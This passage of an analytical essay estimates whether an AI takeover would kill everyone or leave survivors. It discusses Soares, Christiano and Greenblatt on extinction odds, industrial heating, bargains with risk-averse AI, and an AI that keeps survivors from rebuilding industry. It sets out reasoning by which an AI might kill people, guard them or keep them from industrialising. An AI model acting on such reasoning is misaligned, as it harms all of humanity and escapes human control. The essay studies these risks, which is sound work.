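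AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that remote communities might live through the takeover itself, because an AI might not bother to hunt people who posed no threat. It argues that they would die later, as the AI's growing industry covered the land with factories or heated the planet.

By a rough calculation, industry could overheat the Earth within centuries or even a decade, depending on how fast it grows. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. If the sun were 10% brighter, the Earth would absorb about 24 more watts per square metre, enough to start a runaway greenhouse effect. Releasing that much heat would take about 600 times today's energy use. At 2% growth a year, energy use would reach that level in about 320 years. If it doubled every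 year, it would get there in a little over nine, and the planet would become too hot for people before then. This assumes that the energy comes from a source like nuclear fusion on Earth. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, and factories in space would hardly warm it at all.

#### The cost of leaving people alive

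An AI that cared even slightly about people might act differently. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Soares that a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, rather than 99%. He thought keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by perhaps a month, and killing everyone would gain it only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would willingly spend more than that on many minor causes.

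Christiano thought that war between AI systems was the most likely reason everyone would die. A month's delay could mean defeat for an AI at war, though it would matter little to one with no rivals. Weaker AI systems might also kill a great many people during the takeover because they had no safer way to win.

Soares did not expect long wars, since he thought one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. He offered another reason an AI might kill people: a species that had built one superintelligent AI could build a second. A commenter replied that the AI could guard people instead, because even several superintelligent guards per person would use a negligible share of its resources.

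Soares also believes that making an AI care a little about people in the right way is almost as hard as making it fully safe. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on his book's website, If Anyone Builds It, explains why. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked humans might likewise want to alter people. It might also give people whatever they wished for, until one of them wished for everyone's destruction. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work, so a very different mind probably wouldn't develop anything people would recognise as kindness.

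This is a good reason to doubt that life under such an AI would be pleasant, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because many of the strange futures on the book's website still contain people. Soares said his discussions with Christiano had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing humans and change them, though he was unsure what he would finally conclude.

Christiano's argument has a gap too. A billionth of the reachable universe might amount to a whole galaxy. An AI that valued its billionth galaxy as much as its first could like people slightly and still prefer the galaxy to sparing them. It would spare them only if it liked them enough, or if extra galaxies mattered less and less to it.

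#### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems took over against their developers' intentions, on average about half of all people would die, and the chance of extinction within 300 years would be about 25%.

| Reason for extinction | Greenblatt's estimate, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AI systems want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to death | 4% |
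| The struggle for control, if expansion does not kill everyone | 5% |

These come to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share killed is:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The estimate for industrial expansion rests mainly on his view that an AI would probably care at least slightly about people's survival or gain something from it. He gives this an 85% chance, and an 85% chance that it would be enough to save most people from the expansion. Multiplying the two gives 72%. One of his readers put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Replacing the first 85% with 15% lowers the result to 13%. Most of the reader's figure came from the idea, for which there is no evidence, that an AI might keep humans alive in case it later met aliens who valued them.

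Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In the comments on Soares's essay, he first gave a one-in-three chance that a takeover would kill literally everyone, then revised his estimate of the chance that more than 99% of people would die to about 20%. These are considered guesses from someone who has studied the subject closely, and he calls the notes "low-effort". They are still useful for separating the risk of takeover from the risk of extinction. If Carlsmith's 5% for existential catastrophe referred entirely to takeovers, Greenblatt's 25% would imply an extinction risk of a little over 1%.

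#### Bargains

People might also persuade AI systems not to attempt a takeover. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, William MacAskill proposes training them to avoid risks, paying them for their work and creating institutions that let people and AI systems make contracts both can trust.

An AI that is averse to risk would settle for less. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing all the world's resources and will get nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than 10% of them to keep the peace. If it instead values its share of resources by the square root of that share, a guaranteed 4% is worth 0.2 to it and the gamble only 0.1, so it should accept the 4%. The AI would demand more as its chance of winning rose. At 90%, even the cautious AI would want at least 81%. Bargains would therefore work best before AI systems became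 powerful, and only if people kept their promises afterwards.

### Rebuilding under a rival power

Survivors of a volcanic winter or a pandemic could recover as fast as their food, numbers and skills allowed. If an AI had taken control, however, recovery might provoke another attack. AISafety.info suggests that an AI might ignore remote communities only as long as they did not start rebuilding civilisation.

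The possibility of a second superintelligent AI, which worries Soares, would give the first a clear motive to limit what survivors could build. A few thousand farmers could not threaten it, but a country with power stations and chip factories eventually might. An AI that wanted security with little effort could therefore let people farm and raise children while preventing them from industrialising. People might then repopulate much of the Earth without ever regaining control of their future.

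The chance that a global disaster leads to existential catastrophe is *e* + (1 − *e*) × *r*, where *e* is the chance that too few people survive to recover and *r* is the chance that, if enough do survive, they never rebuild. For a nuclear winter, *r* is probably small. For a lasting AI takeover, *r* is close to 1, so the total is close to 1 whatever the value of *e*. Whether an AI would leave survivors therefore matters a great deal to the risk of extinction but very little to the risk of existential catastrophe. It would matter more to the second risk if the AI might break down or lose interest in the Earth, since survivors could then recover.

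#### Surviving without power

People who survived an AI takeover might live comfortably, with food, medicine and even some freedom. This would still count as an existential catastrophe, because they and their descendants would have no say over their future and could lose even that life whenever the AI changed its plans. Humanity would also lose nearly everything it might have achieved beyond the Earth. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could reasonably consider this far better than extinction, while Soares, who cares most about what becomes of the universe, sees much less difference.

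The distinction also affects what campaigners can honestly tell the public. A commenter told Soares that most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about distant galaxies. If extinction is not nearly certain, campaigners should not say it is, just as climate activists should not claim that missing the next emissions target will kill everyone.

#### The aftermath of misuse

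*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes three kinds of risk: misuse, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and "systemic" risks that nobody intends, such as people growing so dependent on AI that they can no longer manage without it. Each would leave the world in a very different state.

Terrorists who used AI to design a pathogen would probably have no lasting control over the survivors, so the chance of recovery would be much the same as after any other equally severe pandemic. The attackers might also die of the disease themselves or run out of supplies.

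A dictator who misused AI to keep power could create a more permanent obstacle. Rebels have often overthrown governments when soldiers refused to shoot, but an army of machines would obey an order to shoot unless someone had designed it not to. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian government that nobody could ever remove as an existential risk, even if it killed relatively few people. People living under such a government might find it hard to distinguish from an AI takeover.

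### AI as protection

AI could also make other disasters less likely. It might help people design cheaper clean energy, crops that tolerate heat, or vaccines against new diseases. Rendall and his co-authors describe several ways it could reduce the risk of war, such as checking whether countries are obeying arms-control agreements or helping leaders avoid misjudgements caused by fear and haste. Faster economic growth could also ease conflicts over scarce resources.

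They find just as many ways in which AI could make war more likely. It might find submarines that carry nuclear missiles, tempting a country to strike first or making its rival fear that it would. It could also shorten the time leaders have to decide and leave each side unsure how strong the other is. Some experts doubt that even a superintelligent AI could overcome every countermeasure, but a government would still be quick to attack if it feared that one could. Overall, AI could either raise or lower the risk of war.

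The environmental benefits look more likely, partly because warming is slow. AI that speeds up research over the next few decades could still prevent much of the warming expected after 2100. But this would widen the gap between the two threats, because environmental risk would fall while the danger from AI remained.

AI makes humanity as a whole safer only if it removes more risk than it adds. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI and about 0.09% from nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events combined. By these estimates, even if AI eliminated all three dangers, it would add about four times as much risk as it removed. The estimates don't include climate change, which would have to be much more dangerous than all three together to reverse the result.

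The balance looks better for AI over a longer period. If the danger from AI came only once and its protection lasted forever, the protection would eventually outweigh the danger. But people could still get that protection later if they built AI more slowly. On the superforecasters' figures, the other three dangers together pose an extinction risk of about 0.012% per decade, so a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by more than about a thirtieth. This calculation counts only extinction, so it leaves out everyone whom AI might have saved from disease or poverty in those ten years. It also assumes that reckless developers would not build AI first if careful ones waited.
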